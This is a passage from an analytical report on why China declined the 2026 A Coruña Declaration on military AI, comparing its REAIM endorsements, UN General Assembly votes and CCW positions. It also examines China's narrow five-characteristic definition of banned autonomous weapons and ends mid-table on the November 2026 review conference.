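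The declaration leaves out the commission's proposal for a binding agreement that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The commission's wording was narrower than the clause in the Seoul Blueprint and close to what Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024, so China might have found it easier to accept, at least in a non-binding form. The commission also suggested that states could make the commitment through national policy declarations.

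The declaration also doesn't include a permanent international dialogue on military AI or a central network of experts. The commission suggested the dialogue could start from a yearly REAIM meeting and later become part of the UN system. This would have made REAIM more permanent at first, which Beijing might have disliked, but could eventually have moved the discussion to the UN, the forum China prefers. RSIS thought states were wary of the cost of new bodies.

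The declaration also omits a prohibition on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously, and this omission matters more to what China could accept. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), listed that prohibition among its "red lines" in remarks on the report in October 2025. China had written in 2022 that acceptable weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" if they remained under human control, and that general prohibitions might weaken countries' legitimate defence. By leaving out a prohibition China had clearly opposed, the endorsers brought the declaration closer to China's position than the expert report was.

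HCSS (2026), the Hague think tank that runs the commission's secretariat, is more positive about the commission's influence. It wrote that the declaration's reference to the report demonstrated a "direct contribution" to policy. In the declaration, states only "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. But they do single out its emphasis on risk-based governance, which resembles China's proposal to regulate military AI by levels of risk.

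### More specific on procedure, looser on the use of force

The next table shows how far the text changed from the version that China had endorsed in 2023.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Warns that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Commits endorsers to discuss testing protocols | Testing requirements in doctrine and procurement, tied to defined uses |
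| Legal review of weapons | Nothing | Encourages "effective legal review procedures" | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
| Records | Nothing | Personnel should be able to trace a system's outputs | Audit trails, documentation and incident reporting |
| Openness between states | Exchange good practices | Encourages confidence-building measures without listing them | Lists policy-sharing, exercises, visits and crisis communications |
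| Human role | Humans remain responsible; "human oversight" | Measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Support human judgement; involvement depends on context |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | Nothing |

The first four rows move steadily from general statements to practices that an outsider could ask about. In 2023 the Netherlands and the other participants recognised that too little testing might lead to "inadvertent harm", a statement that a state could hardly fail to comply with. By 2026 a journalist could ask a defence ministry the yes-or-no question of whether its purchasing rules contained testing requirements.

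The last two rows do not follow this pattern. The text on the human role was firmest in 2024, when endorsers referred to control over the use of force, and became looser again in 2026. The nuclear clause appeared once and then disappeared. The hosts seem to have found it easier to add detail about how ministries should manage AI than about what armies may do with it, probably because detail about military use would have lost them more endorsements.

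Jin's complaint that the declaration is vague, as Geopolitechs reported it, therefore does little to explain China's change of mind, because China endorsed a much vaguer document in 2023. Jin also wrote that the provisions were too general to deal with autonomous weapons, algorithmic bias and battlefield misjudgement. He has a good case on autonomous weapons, which the declaration mentions only in the name of the CCW's expert group. His case is weaker on bias and misjudgement, because the endorsers name both dangers and recommend testing, training and crisis communications that could reduce them.

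The greater detail could itself have deterred China. Just Security called the 2026 text "more prescriptive" than the Blueprint and argued that the absence of key states "cannot be decoupled" from the shift towards more detailed measures. Without official explanations, this is an inference from timing. It fits China better than some other states, such as Israel, which had already declined in 2023, when the document contained hardly any specific measures.

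Yasmin Afina's remark about unease over "more concrete policies" is better evidence, because she advised on the process and had served in the Global Commission's expert group. It shows that detail was an obstacle for some governments, perhaps including some that already did much of what the text recommended. But Waldersee did not name them, so we can't tell whether China was among them.

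## Does China accept in the General Assembly what it declined at A Coruña?

In December 2025 China voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea. Two months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña Declaration. The vote shows that China will support a text from those two governments when it leads only to more discussion. The resolution contained none of the declaration's national measures, so the vote doesn't show that China would accept them at the UN.

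### Five votes in three years

The General Assembly has passed two series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI as a whole. Austria leads the first, which began in 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea lead the second, which began in 2024. The table shows the votes in the full Assembly. The number before each slash is the Assembly's annual session.

| Resolution | Subject | Main request | For–against–abstaining | China |
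|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | A report on states' views | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 79/62, 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Consultations in New York | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 79/239, 24 December 2024 | Military AI | A report on states' views | 159–2–5 | For |
| 80/57, 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
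| 80/58, 1 December 2025 | Military AI | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | 167–5–5 | For |

China abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2025, alongside Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the result on resolution 79/62, and an online post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, gives the 152 votes in favour in 2023. China also abstained when the First Committee considered the 2023 draft, and Computer Weekly listed it with seven others, including Iran, Israel and Türkiye.

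The First Committee's totals differ slightly from the full Assembly's because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In 2024 the committee approved the draft on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In autumn 2026, 163 states seem to have voted in favour, the figure given in another of the campaign's articles, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear whether China, which had abstained for three years, was among them.

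China did not change its votes when the United States did. The United States supported the first resolution on military AI and opposed the second, while China voted for both. On autonomous weapons, the United States neither opposed nor abstained in the 2023 committee vote, but voted against in 2025. China abstained both times. This is some evidence that Beijing is not waiting for Washington to move first.

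### A resolution that asked for three days of talks

The Dutch delegate who introduced the draft of resolution 80/58 to the First Committee on 6 November 2025 described a "gradual step by step approach" and said that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". These quotations come from UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record that may contain small errors. The main new element was the meeting in Geneva, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report on military AI, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and possible next steps. The UN's disarmament office would then send the First Committee a written factual summary.

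The meeting was open to much the same participants as a REAIM summit, including academics, campaigners and companies, but every UN member could attend without a host's invitation. The UN secretariat put the cost at about $78,000.

A government that voted for resolution 80/58 did not have to change anything in its armed forces. Its foreign ministry could send a diplomat to Geneva to discuss, for example, software that recommends targets. Under the A Coruña Declaration, a defence ministry buying such software should have its lawyers review any AI-enabled weapon and include testing requirements in its purchasing rules, and the army should keep an audit trail. Bruun and colleagues describe many of the conversations on AI and security in 2025 as still exploratory, meaning that governments were agreeing on terms and concerns more than on ways to deal with them.

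Besides its modest request for talks, the resolution affirmed a role for human rights law as well as humanitarian law, used the language of "responsible" military AI, and mentioned the REAIM summits. Several governments objected to at least one of these points, so China's vote is more informative than a vote on the request for talks alone would have been.

### Russia raised the objections that we might expect from China

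Russia voted against the draft. Its delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted "to promote an exclusively Western approach" to military AI. The delegate objected that the draft rested on the "so called concept of responsible use", that its criteria, such as being human-centred and trustworthy, were not found in humanitarian law, and that the text promoted "non inclusive" formats, above all the REAIM summit.

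Jin Liang, like Zhu and Su, had made similar complaints about REAIM. The Chinese government's white paper, published four days before the Assembly voted, attacked the exclusive standards of certain blocs. If these objections had been decisive for Beijing, it could have voted with Russia or abstained with Iran, whose delegate called responsible application an ambiguous notion and warned against a few countries monopolising new technology.

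China voted yes in the General Assembly, even though the text used the word "responsible", mentioned REAIM and was written by the Netherlands and South Korea.

The Assembly, however, lets a government qualify its support. The committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs of the draft before voting on the whole. India, which also declined the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026, voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs about human rights law and told the committee why. Mexico, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, also voted for the resolution but abstained on several paragraphs. Its delegate said that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" meant before UN members had been able to agree on it, and pointed to the gap between countries that already use military AI and those that do not. This objection is close to Zhu and Su's argument.

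China may have found it easier to agree in the General Assembly, where it could have registered a reservation, than at a REAIM summit, which has no procedure for reservations.

China does not seem to have used the First Committee to explain an objection to REAIM. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists seven states that explained their votes on military AI, and China is not among them. China might have abstained on a paragraph without comment. On the paragraph that Russia criticised for promoting REAIM, only seven states abstained and none voted against. Still, if China thought REAIM was an illegitimate place to write principles, it could easily have told the whole UN so three months before A Coruña.

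China also supported the resolution without joining complaints about how it treated human control. Egypt, which helped to prepare the resolution, said that human control should not appear in "a thinned out manner", and Mexico regretted the resistance to clear references to it. China insists on human control in nearly every speech on the subject, so its silence here makes it less likely that the declaration's loose wording on the human role kept China from endorsing it.

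The committee approved the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to both UN Transcripts and Reaching Critical Will.

### How much a yes vote proves

China was one of many states that voted for the General Assembly resolution but did not endorse the A Coruña declaration. By July 2026, 45 states had endorsed the declaration, so at least 122 of the 167 that voted for the resolution had not. Many of them had not attended the summit, and some had not been invited. But India was invited to REAIM summits and made the same choices as China, although it does not share China's stated view that the UN should make the rules.

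China also had little to lose by voting yes, since the resolution was going to pass whatever China did. Voting no would have put it in a group of six with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, and against nearly all the developing countries for which it claims to speak.

A General Assembly vote on the declaration's own list of measures would test whether the forum was the obstacle, because the text would stay the same. If China voted for the list, Beijing's explanation would look very strong. If it abstained, the measures themselves would be the more likely obstacle. Nobody has put that list to a vote at the UN, so the next table shows the nearest available comparison.

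| Forum | General principles or discussion | More specific demands |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM | Call to Action, 2023: endorsed | Blueprint, 2024, and Pathways, 2026: declined |
| General Assembly | Military AI, 2024 and 2025: voted for | Autonomous weapons and nuclear command, both 2025: abstained |

In both forums China supported the general texts but not the more specific ones, which suggests that content mattered more than the host. The comparison is rough, because the Assembly's more specific texts concerned nuclear weapons and steps towards a treaty, neither of which resembles a request to keep audit trails. The earlier votes on autonomous weapons also do not fit the pattern, since China abstained even when the Assembly asked for very little.

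### Why autonomous weapons are different

In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In 2024 the Assembly asked him to do the same for military AI. China voted for that request and sent him its five principles in reply. Both were requests for a report, so they cannot differ much in how far they restrict an army, and something else must explain China's different votes.

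The most likely explanation is that autonomous weapons already had a forum that China liked. The CCW's expert group, where China has a veto, had been working on them since 2017. Military AI as a whole had no comparable UN forum before the Dutch and South Korean resolution. China could therefore welcome that resolution as a start, while seeing the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons as competition for the CCW.

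That reading supports Beijing's claim to care about where rules are made. But China asks for both universal participation and consensus, and the CCW offers only consensus while the Assembly offers only universal participation. Austria and its partners took the issue of autonomous weapons to the Assembly, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, with 96 states taking part. Bruun and colleagues report that some governments found the Assembly attractive because every state has a mission in New York, whereas not all have one in Geneva. China still abstained on the resolution that set up the consultations, which suggests that it values consensus more than universal participation when it can't have both.

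Protecting the CCW does not fully explain the 2025 abstention, though. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the work their own experts had begun. Most states still considered the CCW the best place for the subject, according to Bruun and colleagues, and 164 of them evidently saw no conflict between that view and voting yes.

Reaching Critical Will lists China among the states that explained their votes on this draft but does not give China's wording. One likely objection is to the phrase about future negotiations. The expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether there would be a binding treaty. A government that wants to keep that question open has a reason to abstain when the Assembly starts to answer it. Abstaining also lets China avoid opposing a treaty without speeding one up,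 the comfortable position Mako complains of.

Poland and Türkiye, both NATO members, also abstained, so an abstention is not a sign of distinctively Chinese plans.

### The best case for Beijing's explanation

The timing supports the forum argument better than China's yes vote alone does. In February 2023, when China endorsed the Call to Action, the General Assembly had no process on military AI as a whole. By the Seoul summit in September 2024, South Korean officials were about to start one. By the A Coruña summit, that process had existed for more than a year. China might have accepted REAIM's first document because nothing better was available, then stopped endorsing REAIM documents once the subject was moving to the UN.

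This account fits all three REAIM decisions and both Assembly votes on military AI. It also explains how China could support REAIM's founders in the General Assembly but decline to endorse the declaration at A Coruña without contradicting itself. No Chinese official seems to have given this explanation, but it doesn't depend on a hidden motive or a change in China's principles.

The account's weak point is that China did not have to choose between the two forums, since REAIM's founders were working in both. It is therefore much more convincing if China, once it had the forum it wanted, proposed rules there.

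### What China brought to Geneva

The exchanges that resolution 80/58 set up took place in Geneva in June 2026. Shen Jian spoke for China on 15 June, and Fudan University published a summary a week later.

Shen said that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and that using it responsibly mattered for everyone's security. He cited Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, which is later and broader than the AI initiative of 2023, as guidance for governing new technologies. He asked the international community to pursue peace and justice, be prudent and responsible, uphold humanitarian principles and consult multilaterally. He repeated China's demand for human control and for a framework with universal participation, and wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role". That phrase is as modest as the "due role" Li Chijiang had mentioned in A Coruña, and may be another translation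 of the same term.

The summary contains no specific measures. It includes no proposal for how to test a system, what records an army should keep, which systems belong in which risk category, or when states should begin to negotiate. It also omits the testing system based on levels of risk that China proposed to the Secretary-General in 2025. However, the summary is only a few sentences long, so Shen may have said more, and opening addresses rarely include technical detail. The speech also doesn't show what Chinese diplomats proposed during the rest of the three days.

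Still, this UN meeting was open to every state and had proposals for norms and next steps on its agenda, so it met nearly every condition China had set for a proper forum. If Beijing had declined the declaration because it wanted to write such measures at the UN instead, June was a natural time to start. But Shen's recorded remarks are no more concrete than Li's speech in Spain, and less concrete than the declaration.

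### Vocabulary and money

China's language moved slightly closer to REAIM's later in the year. On 8 October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). "Responsible use" is, at least in English, the phrase that Jin had found too vague to endorse eight months earlier. The closest principle in the earlier list of five was "prudence and responsibility".

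Sun also supported a role for the UN in developing governance frameworks, which is more specific than Shen's wording. He said China would again submit to the Assembly its own draft resolution on the peaceful uses of science and technology. China therefore introduces resolutions there when a subject matters enough to it. It does not seem to have submitted a draft resolution on military AI, and has left that to the Netherlands and South Korea.

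Beijing has put some money into the UN's work, however. In summer 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that, according to the centre's director, Robin Geiss, China and the other four major nuclear powers all helped to fund it. The centre launched a forum on military AI in October, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. China's contribution slightly supports its claim to want this work done at the UN. But the United States also contributed, despite its promise to reject any UN control over AI, so a contribution evidently doesn't commit a government to accepting rules.

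### Which explanation fits the votes

Rivalry with the United States is the weakest explanation for China's votes, though it may still affect what China builds. China voted for military AI resolutions both when the United States supported them and when it opposed them, and it began abstaining on autonomous weapons resolutions when Washington was not opposing them.

Beijing's explanation is stronger than its critics usually allow. China treats forums differently, it supported the UN's process from the beginning, and the timing of that process could explain why it endorsed a REAIM document only once. But this explains China's choice of forum better than it explains what China wants to agree on. China abstained when the Assembly asked for work on autonomous weapons to continue in China's preferred forum. It also got an open UN meeting on military AI, but seems to have offered only principles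 there.

The critics' explanation fits China's broad pattern of supporting discussion and holding back when a text becomes more specific, but it accounts less well for China's abstention in 2023 on a request for a report that could hardly have constrained its army. The critics would have to argue that China saw the report as the first step towards a treaty, which is plausible because each year's resolution went somewhat further than the last. But the same reasoning should have made China wary of the military AI resolutions, which the sponsors openly called a step-by-step process.

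The two explanations together therefore fit best. China seems to want military AI discussed at the UN, autonomous weapons kept in a body where it has a veto, and national measures left to each country. The last preference conflicts most directly with the A Coruña Declaration, and that conflict would remain if the declaration moved to the General Assembly. If the Netherlands and South Korea put testing requirements and audit trails into a General Assembly resolution, China's vote on those paragraphs would be much better evidence of its position than anything it has done so far.

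## Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it had five features at once: it is lethal, acts without any human control, cannot be stopped, attacks indiscriminately, and teaches itself abilities that nobody expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. China reached this position during the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, after starting out more concerned about them.

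### What worried China in 2016

China's diplomats set out their early view in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), which they gave to the CCW's review conference that December. They doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and wrote that the weapons could not judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. They also wrote that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for using them, and expected them to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent.

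In its 2016 paper, China concluded that the law had a gap and supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It considered national legal reviews of new weapons useful but unable to close the gap, because they differ from state to state and are not binding. Nine years later, the A Coruña Declaration recommended such reviews. By the standard of the 2016 paper, China could have criticised the declaration for asking too little.

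In its 2016 paper, China also argued, as it has ever since, that states must agree on a definition before they can settle anything else. It wanted a strict account of what humans must do, and it rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. That objection was fair, but China's later papers rely on the phrase "human control", which they explain mainly as the ability to suspend a weapon.

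### Five characteristics

In April 2018 the CCW's expert group met for a week in Geneva, and China submitted a new paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted the five characteristics in it, which China repeated in 2022 with small changes:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough charge, or has other means, to kill.
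2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls the weapon during "the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: by interacting with its surroundings, the weapon learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

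The requirement of indiscriminate effect was a large change from 2016. China had then treated the failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers as a likely defect of autonomous weapons in general, so a weapon that picked its own targets was suspect until someone showed that it could make the distinction. Now that failure was part of the definition, and a weapon that could make the distinction would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even if humans had little control over it.

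On 13 April, the last day of the meeting, China's delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, listed China among 26 countries that wanted a ban. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

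Kania suggested that Beijing might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on such weapons matters more. She also thought China's army was unlikely to want fully autonomous weapons. Its command culture is highly centralised, and it hesitates to give even its own officers much freedom. If she is right, China could support a ban on weapons that nobody controls without giving up anything its commanders wanted.

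### A weapon must have all five

Kania assumed that a weapon must have all the characteristics she quoted to count, though the quoted text left this unclear. China later confirmed her reading. China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It proposed that states work towards a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

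The rest of the 2022 paper makes sense only if a weapon must have all the listed characteristics to be banned. China wrote that acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but if one characteristic were enough for a ban, lethality alone would rule them all out.

China said the list should include, but not be limited to, these five basic characteristics, so states could add others. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower. China also asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which suggests that its own diplomats found these two hard to apply.

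### Testing two weapons against the definition

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Suppose an army launches one to destroy enemy radars. It searches an area for two hours, recognises a radar by its signal and attacks without human approval. An operator follows its flight on a screen and can recall it until the final dive.

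Suppose the same army also has a swarm of forty armed drones. An officer sends them to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. The drones divide the targets among themselves, and each adjusts its search to what the others have found. The officer doesn't control any single drone but can order the whole swarm to abort.

| Characteristic | Loitering munition with recall | Swarm with an abort command |
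|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Doubtful: nobody chooses the radar, but an operator watches and can intervene | Doubtful: nobody assigns the targets, but an officer can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | No | No |
| Attacks regardless of target | No: it looks for radars | No: it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No: its software stays the same | Probably not: its designers intended it to adjust |
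| Would China's ban cover it? | No | No |

Neither weapon comes close to meeting China's definition of a banned weapon. The munition clearly meets one of the characteristics, and the swarm might meet three on the strictest reading. The recall and abort commands alone would exempt both.

This remains true even if the weapons work badly. If the munition destroys a hospital's equipment after mistaking it for a radar, it still has not attacked "regardless" of its target. The swarm may meet the test of evolution if it develops a tactic its designers did not expect, but the officer can still call it off.

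The ability to stop a weapon may also be of little use in practice. The enemy could jam the radio link, and the swarm would continue because it never received the abort command. Or the drones could find and strike a vehicle within five seconds, before the officer has understood what is on the screen. China's definition does not require the command to work under jamming or leave anyone enough time to use it. A manufacturer could therefore take a weapon with all five characteristics outside the ban by adding a stop button.

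China's armed forces have used a much broader definition. Kania quotes a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms that defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Both weapons in the example would meet this definition. The diplomats had this simpler description available in Chinese when they wrote theirs, although a dictionary has a different purpose from a treaty, and armies often study far more than they would agree to ban.

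### How little the ban would add

Critics such as Mako object that such a ban covers almost no weapon an army would want. The example supports them, since a commander has little use for a machine that kills friend and enemy alike and that nobody can switch off. Kania called such a ban a possible "symbol" that could implicitly legitimize other autonomous weapons, including some fully autonomous ones.

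The ban would also add little to existing law, because international humanitarian law already prohibits the use of any weapon that meets China's test of indiscriminate effect. A specific ban can still help, because it removes the need to argue over each case and can discourage armies from investing in a technology. The protocol on blinding lasers is often cited as a success because states agreed on it before anyone had used such lasers in war, but it banned a weapon that armies could plausibly have wanted.

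The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two broader bans, one on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and one on those that target people. The first resembles China's characteristic of evolution, but the ICRC would ban a weapon for unpredictability alone. The radar-hunting munition would probably remain legal under the ICRC's proposal. If its maker reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers, the ICRC would ban it, but China would not as long as someone could still recall it.

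China's ban is therefore very narrow, as we would expect from the critics' explanation for its refusal at A Coruña. But China at least names a category of weapons that it would prohibit by treaty, and other military powers have not offered more. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on that month's review conference.

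China's definition cannot directly explain the refusal either, because the A Coruña Declaration does not ban any weapon. China could have endorsed the declaration without changing the five characteristics in its definition.

### Weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable

China's 2022 paper is stricter about which weapons China would allow. China would accept an autonomous weapon only if it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The swarm would arguably fail these conditions whenever the enemy jammed its radio link.

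Some weapons fit neither category. If the radar-hunting munition had no radio link, because a link would help the enemy find it, nobody could recall it after launch. It would be lethal, act without human control and be impossible to terminate, but it would attack only radars and would not learn. China's ban would not cover it, because it would lack two of the five characteristics. It would also fall outside the acceptable category, because nobody could suspend it.

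China does not say in the paper what states should do with a weapon that falls outside the ban but fails the conditions for acceptable weapons. The omission is serious because weapons without a communications link appeal to armies that expect jamming. If such weapons are allowed, the conditions mean little, and if they are forbidden, China has proposed a much broader ban than its critics realise. The wording favours the narrower ban, since China asks for an international instrument only for weapons with all five characteristics.

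China would leave each country to regulate acceptable autonomous weapons itself. It also asks states to restrain their research and development, train the people who build and operate the weapons, and ensure the "necessary" interaction between humans and machines throughout a weapon's life. An army that took these requests seriously would have to change how it develops weapons, but no outsider could require it to do so. For example, a country that built an autonomous swarm would decide for itself whether the swarm's abort command was good enough.

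### A ban on use only

When campaigners asked China's delegation in 2018 to explain its announcement, the delegation replied that China supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. For this reason, Wareham's report puts an asterisk next to China in its list of supporters.

Even with a very broad definition, a ban on use would let a country design, test and stockpile autonomous weapons, as long as it did not fire them in a war. Its rivals would know about the stockpile, or suspect that it existed, and would have a reason to build their own. In a crisis, each government would then depend on the others keeping a promise that they could break within hours. On the day of the announcement, as Kania noted, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which a ban on use would not have affected.

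China's position had parallels in other texts. The blinding-laser protocol, which China had proposed as a model in 2016, bans the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development. The chair's rolling text contained a smaller exception of the same kind. The January 2026 draft would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for working out countermeasures, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The chair said he had taken the idea from the treaty on cluster munitions. Some participants replied that the exception was a loophole and that the draft left out the reporting duties attached to it in that treaty.

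It is unclear whether China still wants a ban on use alone. In 2022 it wrote of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", without mentioning use. But it again cited the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow.

### China's reply to its critics

China defends the narrow definition by arguing that autonomy in itself does no harm. The 2022 paper describes a "killing chain" of steps from observing a target to attacking it, and argues that a weapon can perform some of them by itself without having indiscriminate effects. For example, a reconnaissance drone that flies and navigates entirely on its own raises no humanitarian concern if it doesn't use this autonomy to kill. China also wants the experts to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between defensive and offensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and those aimed at people.

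A broad ban could stigmatise lawful and useful automation, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot, so the crew switches the gun to automatic and it selects and fires at targets by itself. A treaty that banned every weapon able to do this would make the crew less safe without protecting any civilians. China's concern about legitimate defence is reasonable in such cases, and many governments share it.

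However, this argument against a very broad ban does not justify China's very narrow one. States could keep the ship's gun legal without exempting every weapon that a person can stop. They could exempt weapons that fire only at missiles, or limit where and for how long a weapon may operate.

China's definition would exempt a weapon that learns unpredictably if it can also recognise a target such as a tank. A defender of the definition could argue that weapons that rewrite their own behaviour may arrive sooner than critics expect, so states should ban the worst of them early. That is a good reason to ban such weapons, but it doesn't justify the exemption.

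China's other main argument is that states cannot ban what they have not defined. A vague ban would do little, since every government would say that its own weapons fell outside it. But, as Mako argues, insisting on a definition first also makes it easy to delay a ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama answered this argument in a working paper of 13 November 2026. They wrote that states should deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion, 日本時事新聞 reported. Negotiators often settle definitions last, because a government cares more about the boundary of a category once it knows what rules will apply to it.

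### The experts agree on a broader description

The expert group had been working on the rolling text since 2024 under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

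China's best-documented position on the draft concerns the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep in 2025. In the January 2026 version, the chair's team removed a passage defining the word and restored "identify", so that the text again described weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Acheson reported that some participants objected to restoring "identify" because each additional function a weapon must perform by itself narrows the description. China's five characteristics narrow it much further.

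The experts adopted their final report by consensus at a session that was due to end on 4 September 2026 but ran into the next morning. They described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technical components that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They excluded weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time.

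The description kept the lethality requirement that China wanted, but it does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. The munition and the swarm from the example would both count as lethal autonomous weapons under it, although neither would under China's 2018 definition.

China did not block the report and soon referred to it as a basis for further work. Any concession on the definition was probably minor, because the experts did not propose to ban the weapons they described. They recommended that states keep them under a responsible human command, place suitable limits on their targets, duration and area of operation, and make it possible to deactivate them where feasible. They also wrote that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. China had already accepted most of this in 2022, and its demand that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time"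 is stricter than the experts' wording.

The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. China has accepted a broad description of the weapons that states should manage, but we can't tell from this whether it would accept an equally broad ban.

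### "When the conditions are mature"

In recent years China has supported a binding treaty in principle, but only when it considers conditions right. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) calls it "necessary" to reach a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and asks for consensus on definition, characterisation and scope as soon as possible. The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiations "when the conditions are mature" and says that states should first agree on working characterisations and the scope of regulation.

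The following month, China gave the CCW a working paper that did not mention a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. China wrote that the experts should continue their discussions under their existing mandate, "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". The omission may not mean much, because the paper is only nine paragraphs long and has more about clearing landmines than about autonomous weapons.

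With the experts' report of September 2026, states had agreed on a characterisation, one of the two things China had asked for, so the condition could now be tested. Days later, states met to prepare the review conference, and China spoke first in the general debate. It supported "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped states would use the report to reach "a commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China did not say whether the rules should be binding and did not ask for negotiations.

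Other speakers in the same debate were clearer. Sri Lanka, which spoke next, asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Austria and Panama also wanted binding rules. Russia said the solution lay purely in complying with existing law. China's support for new rules put it closer than Russia to the states that wanted binding rules, but a plan of work is much less than those states were asking for.

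On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞, as it had on the Assembly's resolutions in the previous three years. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

If the lack of a shared characterisation had been the main obstacle, China might have been expected to vote yes. It can plausibly argue that its condition is still only half met, because the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit, which is part of the scope of regulation. It may also dislike the Assembly telling the CCW what to do. But China has never said how much agreement on scope would be enough, or who decides when conditions are mature, so it can support a treaty indefinitely without having to negotiate one.

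### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what the experts should do next. They started from a draft by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The table compares his draft with two other proposals and with the outcome.

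| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
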